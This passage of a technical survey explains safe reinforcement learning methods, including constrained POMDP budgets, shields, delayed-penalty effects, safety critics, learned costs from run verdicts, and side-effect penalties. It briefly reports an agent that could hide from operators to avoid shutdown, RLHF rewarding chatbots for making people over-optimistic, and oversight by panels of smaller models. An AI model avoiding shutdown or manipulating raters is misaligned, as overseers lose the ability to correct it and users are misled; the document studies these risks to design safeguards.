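The expected-cost limit has another weakness. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to cross a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. The limit on the expected cost is 5. After the rover sets off towards tunnel A, it gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time.

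The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the reading shows rocks and 2 otherwise. The low cost offsets the high one to give an average of 5, so a policy of taking tunnel A whatever the reading stays within the limit. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues analyse, this policy has an expected reward of 12, while choosing tunnel B at the outset has the same expected cost and a reward of 10. The optimal policy therefore takes the rover through tunnel A even after it has detected rocks, when it could still switch to a route that meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

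This behaviour violates Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any point the agent reaches. A rover that planned again after detecting rocks, with the same limit of 5, would choose tunnel B. Replanning does not solve the problem, because a rover that turns back has wasted its approach to the first tunnel. In tests by Ho and colleagues, replanning cut the average reward from 12.00 to 6.12, while choosing tunnel B at once would have earned 10.

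The violation can occur even when the agent sees the state, as in a 1996 example by Haviv that Chong, Miller and Adaska discuss in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). They preserve a form of the principle by changing the limit at later states. In the cave, that would give the rover a limit of 8 after it detects rocks, which would make the plan consistent but no safer.

Ho and colleagues change the problem instead. They require the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come to stay within the limit after every history that the policy can produce. The agent carries a remaining budget, which starts at the limit and changes with each action:

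new budget = (old budget − C(b, a)) ÷ γ

Dividing by γ converts the budget to its value at the next step. When the rover detects rocks, it has a budget of 5, which rules out tunnel A because that tunnel has an expected cost of 8. The best policy that passes this test takes tunnel B from the start, so the remedy lowers the expected reward from 12 to 10. An optimal policy of this kind never needs to randomise, and it satisfies Bellman's principle if the state includes the belief and the remaining budget.

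The agent can still do damage through bad luck, because the budget limits only expected harm. If there is a 20% chance of rocks ahead, a rover with enough budget may drive on and hit them. Ho and colleagues consider it too conservative to ban every possible violation when the state is hidden.

The paper that introduced the ARCS algorithm compares it with CGCP, which applies only the initial limit. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the remaining budget fell below zero.

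| Problem and cost limit | CGCP: violation rate, reward, cost | ARCS: violation rate, reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave, 5 | 51%, 12.00, 5.19 | 0%, 10.00, 5.00 |
| Tiger with costs, 3 | 75%, −1.69, 3.00 | 0%, −5.75, 2.98 |
| Larger tunnels, 1 | 50%, 1.61, 1.01 | 0%, 1.03, 0.44 |
| RockSample (5,7), 1 | 41%, 11.98, 1.00 | 0%, 11.77, 0.95 |
| RockSample (7,8), 1 | 36%, 10.78, 0.95 | 0%, 6.61, 0.96 |

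In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks with an imperfect sensor. The loss of reward ranges from 2% to well over a third, but the stricter constraint is not the only cause. When Ho and colleagues raised the tiger problem's limit to 1,000, too high to have any effect, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only −1.4 after five minutes of computing, while a standard solver reached 1.93. ARCS also needs every transition and observation probability in advance, and on some problems it may never finish.

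### Treating recent history as the state

An agent that does not know these probabilities cannot compute its belief. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the belief with a window of the last l actions and l + 1 observations, which the agent treats as the state of an ordinary constrained process. The paper proves bounds on both the lost reward and the excess cost after a finite amount of training.

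The method works only if the distant past soon stops mattering. Zaccaria and colleagues express this as filter stability. Take two agents with different histories h and h′, and let both perform the same action a and receive the same observation o. The distance between their beliefs has to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ:

distance(b after h, a, o; b after h′, a, o) ≤ (1 − κ) × distance(b after h; b after h′)

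The assumption suits environments whose hidden state keeps changing. It fails in the tiger problem, where listening does not move the tiger. An agent that has heard ten sounds from the left and one that has heard ten from the right still disagree almost completely about where the tiger is after both hear another from the left. The assumption also fails for any fixed hazard that the agent noticed long ago and has not observed since.

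When the assumption holds, forgetting the earlier history changes the expected reward or cost of a policy by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l ÷ (1 − γ)²

if each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, the window needs 11 steps to bring this bound below 0.1. Given five kinds of observation and four actions, there are about 10¹⁵ windows of that length, and the basic algorithm stores an entry for each.

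The error affects safety as well as reward, because a policy that just meets the limit in the windowed model can exceed it in reality by up to δ(l). Designers can compensate by lowering the limit in the model to d − δ(l). Every policy that meets the lower limit also meets the true one, but the agent loses some reward, and with a short window there may be no policy that meets the lower limit. A longer window reduces the margin needed but requires much more computation.

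Zaccaria and colleagues train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier. Over K rounds, the bounds on the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the safety limit fall in proportion to 1/√K, down to a floor that depends on the window length, the chosen limit and errors in estimating values. The average can meet the limit while individual policies break it, as with the robot that alternates between two routes, so the guarantee does not cover the final policy, which a designer would normally deploy.

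The algorithm was tested on a 7 × 7 grid where the agent receives only noisy labels such as "edge" or "near-hazard". The agent earns more reward for reaching the goal quickly, and each step in an unsafe cell incurs a cost of 1 before discounting.

| Agent | Reward | Cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state, with the limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Uses the full belief, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
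| Uses the full belief, with the limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Learns with a window of 4 | 3.329 | 0.929 |
| Learns with a window of 2 | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| Learns from the latest observation only | 1.599 | 1.374 |

With the limit in force, hiding the state lowers the best reward by about 18%. For an agent that uses its full belief, adding the limit lowers the reward by about 12%. An agent with a window of four earns nearly as much reward as the full-belief agent, but its cost is still 34% over the limit after 10,000 rounds. Zaccaria and colleagues did not lower the model's limit in these runs because they did not assume κ was known. When they did lower it, with a window of three, both cost and reward fell.

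These runs also used exact values computed from the windowed model. Using values estimated from experience instead generally made both reward and safety worse. Under the theory, an agent can learn without knowing the probabilities, but to choose a safe margin, a designer still needs to know κ and how far below the limit the safest policy can get.

### Shields that track every possible state

A shield can enforce the every-state rule both during and after training. It tracks the set B of states the agent might be in. After the agent takes action a and observes z, the shield updates B to contain every state that a could lead to from some state in the old set and in which z is possible. It then blocks any action that could lead from B to an unsafe state or to a set with no safe continuation, such as the four grid cells from which every move might end in a pit.

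The designer must specify which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. The main difficulty is that the number of possible sets of states doubles with every extra state. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the environment into overlapping parts and computes a shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every shield permits it. Each part includes the states just across its border, so its shield can detect an unsafe exit.

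Carr and colleagues tested this in four simulated environments:

- Obstacle: an agent with an uncertain starting point crosses a maze of traps, and learns only whether it is on a trap or at the exit.
- Refuel: a rover with noisy position and battery sensors has to avoid an obstacle and recharge in time.
- Evade: an agent with limited vision has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it.
- Intercept: the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves the grid.

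Splitting the shield cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55 on a 101-state version of Obstacle. On a 401-state version, the smaller shields took 1,605 seconds, while a single shield was unfinished after 100,000. By the state counts Carr and colleagues list, the largest environment the method solved was between 1.6 and 5 times the size of the largest that a single shield could handle, although they say the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than before.

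| Agent | Violations during / after learning | Successful runs during / after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 / 1,023 | 25% / 40% |
| Single shield | 0 / 0 | 90% / 95% |
| Smaller shields | 0 / 0 | 75% / 95% |

Here the shields improved both safety and performance. An agent that keeps falling into traps rarely finds the reward, so blocking actions that lead to them helps it learn. But where the best route carries a small risk, as in the nine-cell grid, a shield would lower the reward. Shields do not limit how long the agent takes to reach its goal.

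The guarantee depends on the map being accurate. If the agent can slip two cells and the map allows for only one, the set B may leave out the agent's true position, and the shield may permit a fatal move. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the need for prior knowledge by learning a range of possible models from sampled transitions and building the shield from that range, but its agents see the state. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies several agents that each see only part of their surroundings, and reports combinations of shield and policy that often reached the goal without a collision.

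### Training with information that the agent will not have

Another approach gives the training process extra information. A simulator contains the exact position of every hazard, even if the finished agent will have only a camera. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this privileged information to train a world model, which learns to predict the results of the agent's actions.

PIGDreamer trains one world model on camera images and another on privileged data, such as the positions of hazards and the agent's velocity. Training pushes the camera model's internal summary towards one that includes the privileged data. The networks that predict reward and cost also use the privileged data, but the policy chooses actions from the camera model alone. A Lagrange multiplier penalises excess cost. Deployment requires only the camera model and the policy.

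On three tasks from the Guard benchmark, Huang and colleagues compared PIGDreamer with SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information.

| Task | SafeDreamer: reward, cost | PIGDreamer: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant among hazards | 2.54, 1.00 | 14.18, 0.92 |
| Ant among ghosts | 10.67, 0.93 | 15.76, 2.28 |
| Humanoid among hazards | 0.34, 10.80 | 2.09, 10.56 |
| Average | 4.52, 4.24 | 10.68, 4.59 |

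On this benchmark, the privileged information raised the agents' average reward by 136% and their training time by 28%. It did not make them safer, as their average cost also rose slightly.

The safety record on a second benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium, is unclear. Huang and colleagues set a cost limit of 2 and report average costs of 12.5, 6.8, 4.2 and 0.4 on four tasks, but another of their comparisons gives costs between 0.9 and 2.0 on the same tasks. The older methods in the first comparison had average costs of about 25 to 39, but their limit was 25.

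Huang and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that agents trained without privileged information underestimate risk. The theorem compares an ordinary agent's value with the average value of agents that see the state. In the tiger problem, an agent that sees the state always opens the right door, which an agent that has to listen cannot do. The gap between the two values therefore measures how much seeing the state helps, and does not show that the ordinary agent misjudges its own risk.

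Extra information can lower reward if the method uses it badly. Three other ways of adding it on the Guard tasks produced average rewards of 1.08 to 3.38, below the 4.52 that SafeDreamer achieved without it. The worst result came from training a teacher with access to the privileged data and then training a student to imitate it. A student that sees only camera images cannot reproduce choices that depend on what the teacher alone can see. An agent learning from an expert's records has the same problem when the expert reacted to a hazard that the records omit.

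PIGDreamer needs a simulator or extra sensors that reveal the relevant hazards during training, though it does not need a map of transitions. Somebody must therefore already know what those hazards are. The camera must also pick up some sign of them, or the policy will have nothing to react to after training, when the extra data is no longer available.

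## Why do delayed penalties weaken caution?

Discounting shrinks a penalty with every step of delay, so a later penalty does less to deter the agent when it chooses. In the example of the hidden hazard with H = 50, acting directly is worth 4 on average and checking first is worth 8, so the agent checks. Suppose the penalty now arrives 60 steps after the action and nothing else changes. With γ = 0.97, the penalty is multiplied by 0.97⁶⁰, or about 0.16, so the 50 counts as about 8. Acting directly is then worth about 8.2, and the agent stops checking, even though it has the correct odds and the damage is as bad as before.

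Checking is the better choice only while the discounted penalty exceeds 10. With a penalty of H and a discount factor of γ, the agent therefore stays cautious only if the penalty arrives in fewer than ln(H ÷ 10) ÷ (−ln γ) steps.

| Discount factor | A penalty of 50 after 60 steps counts as | Acting directly is worth | Longest delay at which the agent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 31 steps |
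| 0.97 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 52 steps |
| 0.99 | 27 | 6.3 | 160 steps |
| 0.999 | 47 | 4.3 | 1,608 steps |

Making a harm more severe offsets only a little extra delay. With γ = 0.97, a harm ten times as large extends the longest delay at which the agent still avoids it from 52 steps to only 128.

When the damage itself comes later, discounting it at least reflects a preference the designer specified, but the discount has no justification when the damage happens at once and only the report is late. A designer who knows the delay can compensate by sending a penalty of 311 instead of 50. But if the delay varies, the larger penalty will count as 229 when it arrives after 10 steps, making the agent far too cautious. If training runs last only 50 steps, a penalty due after 60 never arrives, so no discount factor can help.

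### Finding the cause, and sensing or acting late

Raising γ is enough if the agent already knows what causes the penalty. If it has to learn this from experience, it must also work out which of its many actions caused the penalty, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose the agent tries both acting directly and checking many times to compare them. The result of a single direct action has a standard deviation of 18, and the two options differ by 4 on average. If the agent sees the result of each action separately, about 80 trials of each option make the difference twice its standard error. If it sees only the total over 100 decisions, and the other 99 are direct actions whose results also vary randomly, it needs about 16,000 runs with each option for the same precision.

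Some learning methods would never link an action to its later penalty, however many runs they had. Q-learning, for instance, estimates what will follow an action only from the agent's next observation. If that observation is the same whether or not the agent has set off the hazard, the action's estimated value does not include the later penalty. The agent therefore acts, because it is comparing an average of 9 for acting with 8 for checking.

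Even when the agent's observations carry the information, passing it back one step at a time can fail. *λ-Reachability* (2026) trains safety predictors for humanoid robots and varies how far each update looks ahead before it relies on the predictor's own estimates. Here λ sets that distance and is not a penalty weight. Predictions were close to the best achievable at λ = 0.99. Shorter look-aheads, which average 20 steps at λ = 0.95 and 2 steps at λ = 0.5, did not reliably pass back information about violations far in the future.

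Delays in the agent's own sensors or motors cause trouble even when every penalty is immediate. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, treats such delays as a form of partial observability. With a sensing delay of τ steps, the agent sees the state from τ steps ago. With an actuation delay of τ steps, the next state depends on the command it gave τ steps ago.

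If a robot is two cells from a ledge and its commands take effect two steps late, its last two commands determine whether it goes over. Two "forward" commands will take it over the ledge whatever it orders now, while two "stop" commands will keep it safe. The robot sees the same position in both cases, so the delay makes a process it could otherwise observe fully only partly observable. Adding the two pending commands to the state makes the process fully observable again.

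This remedy requires a bounded delay and a record of the pending commands, and the number of states grows quickly with the delay. With four possible actions and a delay of ten steps, each observed state splits into about a million. A recurrent neural network can learn a summary of the past instead, but Alves Neto notes that such networks become harder to train as the delay grows. In principle, the same remedy would solve credit assignment in the hazard example, because an agent that remembered its last 60 choices would know which penalties to expect, but with two options at each step there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of choices.

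### Cost limits with their own discount factor

Delay can weaken a limit on total cost because the limit usually applies to discounted cost, so a cost counts for less the later it arrives. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines expected cost with the same γ as expected reward. Suppose each hazard the agent sets off has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.05 per decision. Without a delay, acting directly has an expected cost of 0.1, so the agent may do it at most half the time. With a delay of 60 steps and γ = 0.97, the expected discounted cost falls to 0.016, so the agent may act directly every time.

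A limit of exactly zero avoids this, because a positive cost remains positive after any delay. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also argues for a zero limit, but because no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in safety-critical applications. In practice, though, the agent has only estimated costs, which may not be accurate enough to tell 0.016 from zero.

A designer can also discount cost more slowly than reward. With a factor of 0.999 for cost, the delayed cost in the example counts as 0.094, nearly its full value. The designer then has to reset any limit on total discounted cost, because over a long run a steady cost of c per step adds up to about 33c at 0.97 and 1,000c at 0.999.

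Discounting rewards and harms at different rates can also make an agent put off being careful. Suppose H is 9, there is no delay, and the discount factors are 0.97 for rewards and 0.999 for harms. Acting directly now gains 1 more in reward than checking and has an expected harm of 0.9, so the agent acts directly. For the same choice ten steps ahead, the extra reward counts as 0.74 and the harm as 0.89, so the agent plans to check. When it reaches that step, the values are 1 and 0.9 again, so it acts directly instead.

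Like the rover of Ho and colleagues, the agent in *Saute RL* (2022) tracks its remaining budget, but the total cost itself must stay within the limit with probability 1. This requirement can be too restrictive, according to the paper. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the method also discounts reward and cost separately. But a budget protects the agent only if costs are deducted promptly. With a 60-step delay, an agent that acts directly at every step sets off an average of six hazards before it can lose any of its budget.

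Delay also makes Lagrange multipliers lag further behind the policy. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts the penalty before the cost reaches the limit by subtracting a barrier term, −(1/τ) × ln(distance to the limit), which grows as the policy's estimated cost approaches the limit. With τ = 10, the term is 0 at a distance of 1, 0.23 at 0.1 and 0.46 at 0.01. This builds in a margin, but the barrier can react to a cost that has not yet occurred only if the estimate includes it.

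### Learned predictors of future cost

A safety critic is a learned estimate of the future cost from a given state or action. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds this estimate to the cost so far, so that the agent can react before a cost arrives. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that training passes costs backwards, so a state that is still safe can have a high predicted cost if it leads to harm. The paper also notes that a low value may mean either that a violation is unlikely or only that it is far away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, a certain violation 60 steps ahead gets the same value as a 16% chance of an immediate one.

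*Recovery RL* (2020) tunes the safety critic's discount factor separately from the one for reward. When the predicted risk of an action exceeds a threshold, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over. Across six simulated environments, this method generally balanced successes and violations better than five earlier methods. On an object extraction task, methods with a penalty weight were relatively sensitive to the weight's value.

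The critic needs examples of violations to learn from. Recovery RL trains it on records collected beforehand and performed much worse without them. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the agent did not escape in time.

The right look-ahead for the critic depends on the task. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) uses γ = 0.99, which gives a look-ahead of about 100 steps, for robot tasks that last 80 to 120 steps. Its critic scores each state by the worst safety margin still to come. With γ = 1, the score would not distinguish states near danger from clearly safe ones. On one task, changing γ from 0.99 to 0.95 barely changed prediction accuracy.

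*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tested different look-aheads on simulated robots facing stronger disturbances than in training. A look-ahead of 25 steps (half a second) gave the best compromise. Shorter ones missed failures several steps away, while longer ones were harder to train and tended to overestimate risk. So a critic can correct for a delay of roughly the length it was built for, but extending it to much longer delays may bring back excessive caution.

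### Costs inferred from verdicts on whole runs

All these methods need a cost signal for each step. In many settings, a person or a monitoring system can report only whether a whole run was acceptable. That verdict comes late and does not identify which action was at fault.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced RLSF, a method that learns costs from an evaluator's verdicts on whole runs or segments of them. The evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. RLSF gives every state in the segment the same label and trains a classifier on the results. A state receives a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise. The method assumes that the designer knows the cost limit and that each state is either safe or unsafe.

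RLSF can mark harmless states as unsafe. Suppose 60 of every 100 runs that pass through a certain doorway later end in an accident. RLSF marks the doorway as unsafe, even though it is harmless. With enough feedback, the inferred cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that meets the limit on inferred cost also meets the limit on true cost, but it may be too cautious. Chirra and colleagues raised the limit on one task to correct for this excess caution and obtained more reward. They could not know in advance how far to raise it, and raising it too far removes the guarantee.

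RLSF earned a reward of 2,113 with feedback only on whole runs of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The best run of an agent that knew the costs earned 2,787. RLSF broke the speed limit on 0.06% of steps and the other agent on 0.42%. But on harder tasks, RLSF needed a label for every state, so the feedback was no longer delayed. These were the obstacle tasks, where contact was very brief, and a driving simulator, where the first policies were so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

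The method in *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) is given neither the costs nor the limit, and learns from labels that mark all or part of a run as accepted or rejected. It assumes that once a run is rejected for a violation, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable.

A neural network reads the run in order and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the product is about 0.49, and the second step causes most of the drop. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so the costs here are 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02. To have at least 90% of runs accepted, an ordinary constrained learning algorithm can then keep the expected sum of these costs below −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

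This limit is stricter than the requirement it is based on. Suppose 95% of a policy's runs have a predicted probability of 1 and the other 5% have 0.01. The average is 0.95, which satisfies the requirement, but TraCeS would reject the policy because its expected cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, and created the labels by comparing the true cost of each run with a limit of 25. The results for four of them are:

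| Task | Costs known: reward, cost | RLSF: reward, cost, labelled runs | TraCeS: reward, cost, labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6, 21.5 | 41.9, 1.6, 3,244 | 43.2, 16.2, 5,830 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8, 7,479 | 17.4, 11.3, 4,005 |
| Ant | 3,313, 14.4 | 2,221, 5.8, 9,036 | 2,885, 19.5, 4,657 |
| Walker2d | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3, 15,227 | 2,211, 24.1, 5,735 |

TraCeS kept the average cost under 25 on all eight tasks in the main comparison. A simpler method with equally little information exceeded 25 on five of them, and an agent that knew the true costs exceeded it on three. But TraCeS needed thousands of labelled runs. In a small trial with a human evaluator and only 100 labelled runs per training run, it produced acceptable runs more often than RLSF did.

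The costs that TraCeS inferred usually peaked near the step where the total cost crossed the limit, which suggests that it had found the violation. In these tasks, however, the cost arises immediately and only the verdict is late. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, TraCeS could assign the cost to the crash at the end of the belt, long after the agent let go. TraCeS removes the delay between the damage and the verdict, but the agent would still need a good prediction of future cost to connect the damage with its cause.

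### Feedback after simulated consequences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters usually respond right after a conversation, before they can know the consequences of the advice. Their ratings therefore reflect only a forecast of those consequences, which the model's own answer can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for making people too optimistic.

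One proposed remedy is to simulate the consequences of a chatbot's advice before an evaluator rates it. In one setting, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution but cannot see the product details. The customer decides what to buy, a second language model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator rates the conversation knowing whether the purchase met the customer's need. The simulator can generate outcomes without seeing the conversation, which removes the chatbot's incentive to distort the simulator's forecasts.

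Liang and colleagues used larger language models in place of customers and evaluators during training, then ran a study with 200 people. In that study, true utility was −1 for a purchase that did not meet the customer's need and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Share who regretted the purchase |
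|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical ratings before the outcome, so immediate feedback could not have shown which one gave better advice. They were small models from 2024, and the consequence was a single purchase whose success was easy to check. Liang and colleagues warn that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect.

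In the hazard example, a simulator would let the designer attach the full penalty of 50 to the action itself, with no discount for delay. The agent would keep checking even if the simulator missed harms at random, as long as it caught more than one in five. Predictable errors are more dangerous, because the agent can learn to act without checking in the situations where the simulator misses the harm.

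### Tuning the penalty weight as losses come in

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a rule called Calibrated Collective Oversight that adjusts the penalty weight while the agent is running. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ × penalty. The penalty measures how differently a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, score the action and a cautious baseline action. The rule then updates λ much as training updates a Lagrange multiplier, raising it after a loss above the target and lowering it otherwise:

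λ ← λ + η × (loss − α)

where the loss lies between 0 and 1, α is the target for the average loss and η is again the step size.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, λ changes by η × (total loss − αT). Once λ reaches some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any possible gain, and the agent always takes the baseline action. If that action never causes a loss, λ cannot climb past λ̄ + η, which limits how far the total loss can exceed its target. When reports arrive up to D steps late, the agent may cause up to D further losses before the weight catches up. The bound becomes

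average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀) ÷ η + D + 1] ÷ T

where λ₀ is the starting weight. A delay of 100 steps therefore adds at most one percentage point to the bound after 10,000 steps. After 100 steps, it adds 100 percentage points, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

The rule does not discount losses, so a late loss raises λ by as much as a prompt one. The rule also works without identifying which action caused the loss, because it makes the agent more cautious about everything. But it requires a baseline action that is available in every situation and causes no loss, which an agent driving a car may not have, and somebody must eventually report each loss.

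Overman and Bayati tested the rule on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures annotated for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, and five overseers built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 provided the penalty. The loss counted violations the agent could have avoided. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, so it had no loss by definition. Each result is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

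| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations, reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations, reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0%, 35.0 | 0%, 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2%, 39.5 | 6.1%, 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9%, 49.0 | 8.2%, 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7%, 55.5 | 12.0%, 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5%, 54.0 | 30.0%, 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to or below their targets. A target of 15% did not reduce the agent's reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. The agent learned of each loss immediately, so these games did not test the bound for delayed reports.

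In a simulated grid where wildlife was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, Overman and Bayati compared a fixed penalty weight with their rule for adjusting it. In example runs, the adjusted weight reduced summer harm from 88 to 61. In winter, it let the agent explore 36 cells instead of 19, but harm rose from 19 to 55. The rule allows harm up to a target, so it lowers the weight whenever recent losses have been low.

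It therefore suits frequent small losses much better than extremely rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, one full loss raises λ by 0.095, and 19 steps without a loss cancel the increase. If a catastrophe is reported 100 steps late and no other losses occur, λ falls by 0.5 before the report arrives.

Setting the target to zero stops λ from falling, but the agent still has to cause losses before it becomes cautious enough. If λ̄ is 1 and λ starts at 0, the bound allows up to 11 full losses when reports are immediate and up to 111 when they are delayed by 100 steps. Starting λ at λ̄ would prevent all of them, but the agent would then only ever take the baseline action.

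## How can a side-effect penalty register a harm that comes later?

Overman and Bayati's rule makes an agent more careful only after somebody has reported a loss. A side-effect penalty needs no report, so in principle it could penalize the agent for a broken vase before the vase breaks. Whether it does depends on two choices that Krakovna and colleagues distinguish, the baseline and the deviation measure, which turns the difference from the baseline into a number.

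### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Measuring side effects against it can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Eating the sushi makes many states permanently unreachable, and the agent incurs a penalty for that loss. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

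The initial-inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, Krakovna credits the idea to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Levinstein, who imagined a world in which nobody had ever switched the agent on.

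This baseline has a different drawback. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can collect its reward and then end the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting.

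Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized only once for lifting the vase, at the step when it earns the reward. From then on the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone.

| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase rescued from the belt |
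|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world at the start | reason to take it away | no reason to put it back |
| Initial inaction | the world if it had never acted | no reason to take it away | reason to put it back |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped its last action | no reason to take it away | no reason to put it back |

### Turning a difference into a number

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), as γ raised to the number of steps that the fastest route takes, or the best expected value of this if chance is involved. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if no route exists. The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, which asks how hard it would be to get from the current state s to the baseline state s′:

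unreachability = 1 − R(s; s′)

Any irreversible action brings this to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all the states x that the agent might want to reach:

relative reachability = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

AUP replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Turner and colleagues write Qᵢ(s, a) for the best return the agent could get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

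penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The division keeps the result from depending on the units in which the designer happened to write the auxiliary rewards.

To compare the three measures, imagine a room with three vases that nobody can mend, and ignore everything else in it. Each vase is whole or broken, so the room has eight possible states. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one leaves four, and breaking all three leaves one. For AUP, let there be three auxiliary goals, each of which pays 1 for every later step in which one particular vase is whole. With no discount on reachability, a single action then has the following penalties, before multiplying by λ:

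| Vases the action breaks | Unreachability | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues chose to include gains so that the penalty would discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, hiding from its operators increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. The drawback is that AUP also penalizes the agent for improvements. AUP has since become part of larger designs. For example, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a version of AUP, calculated from the agent's beliefs, above the task itself.

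A designer still has to specify which changes matter. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller would choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a measure without information about human preferences probably cannot be useful, and suggested putting it into the weights on different options.

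### The falling vase

Suppose an agent on an upper floor drops a vase, which hits the ground five steps later. The agent's penalty uses the stepwise baseline and compares only whether the vase is whole. Just after the drop the vase is whole, as it would be if the agent had held on to it. At each later step the vase keeps falling whatever the agent does. When it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the broken vase is already part of the baseline and the agent receives no penalty for it.

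Inaction rollouts let a side-effect penalty register a later harm. After the agent drops a vase, it predicts two futures in which it takes no further action. One starts with the vase in the air and the other with the vase still in the agent's hand. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

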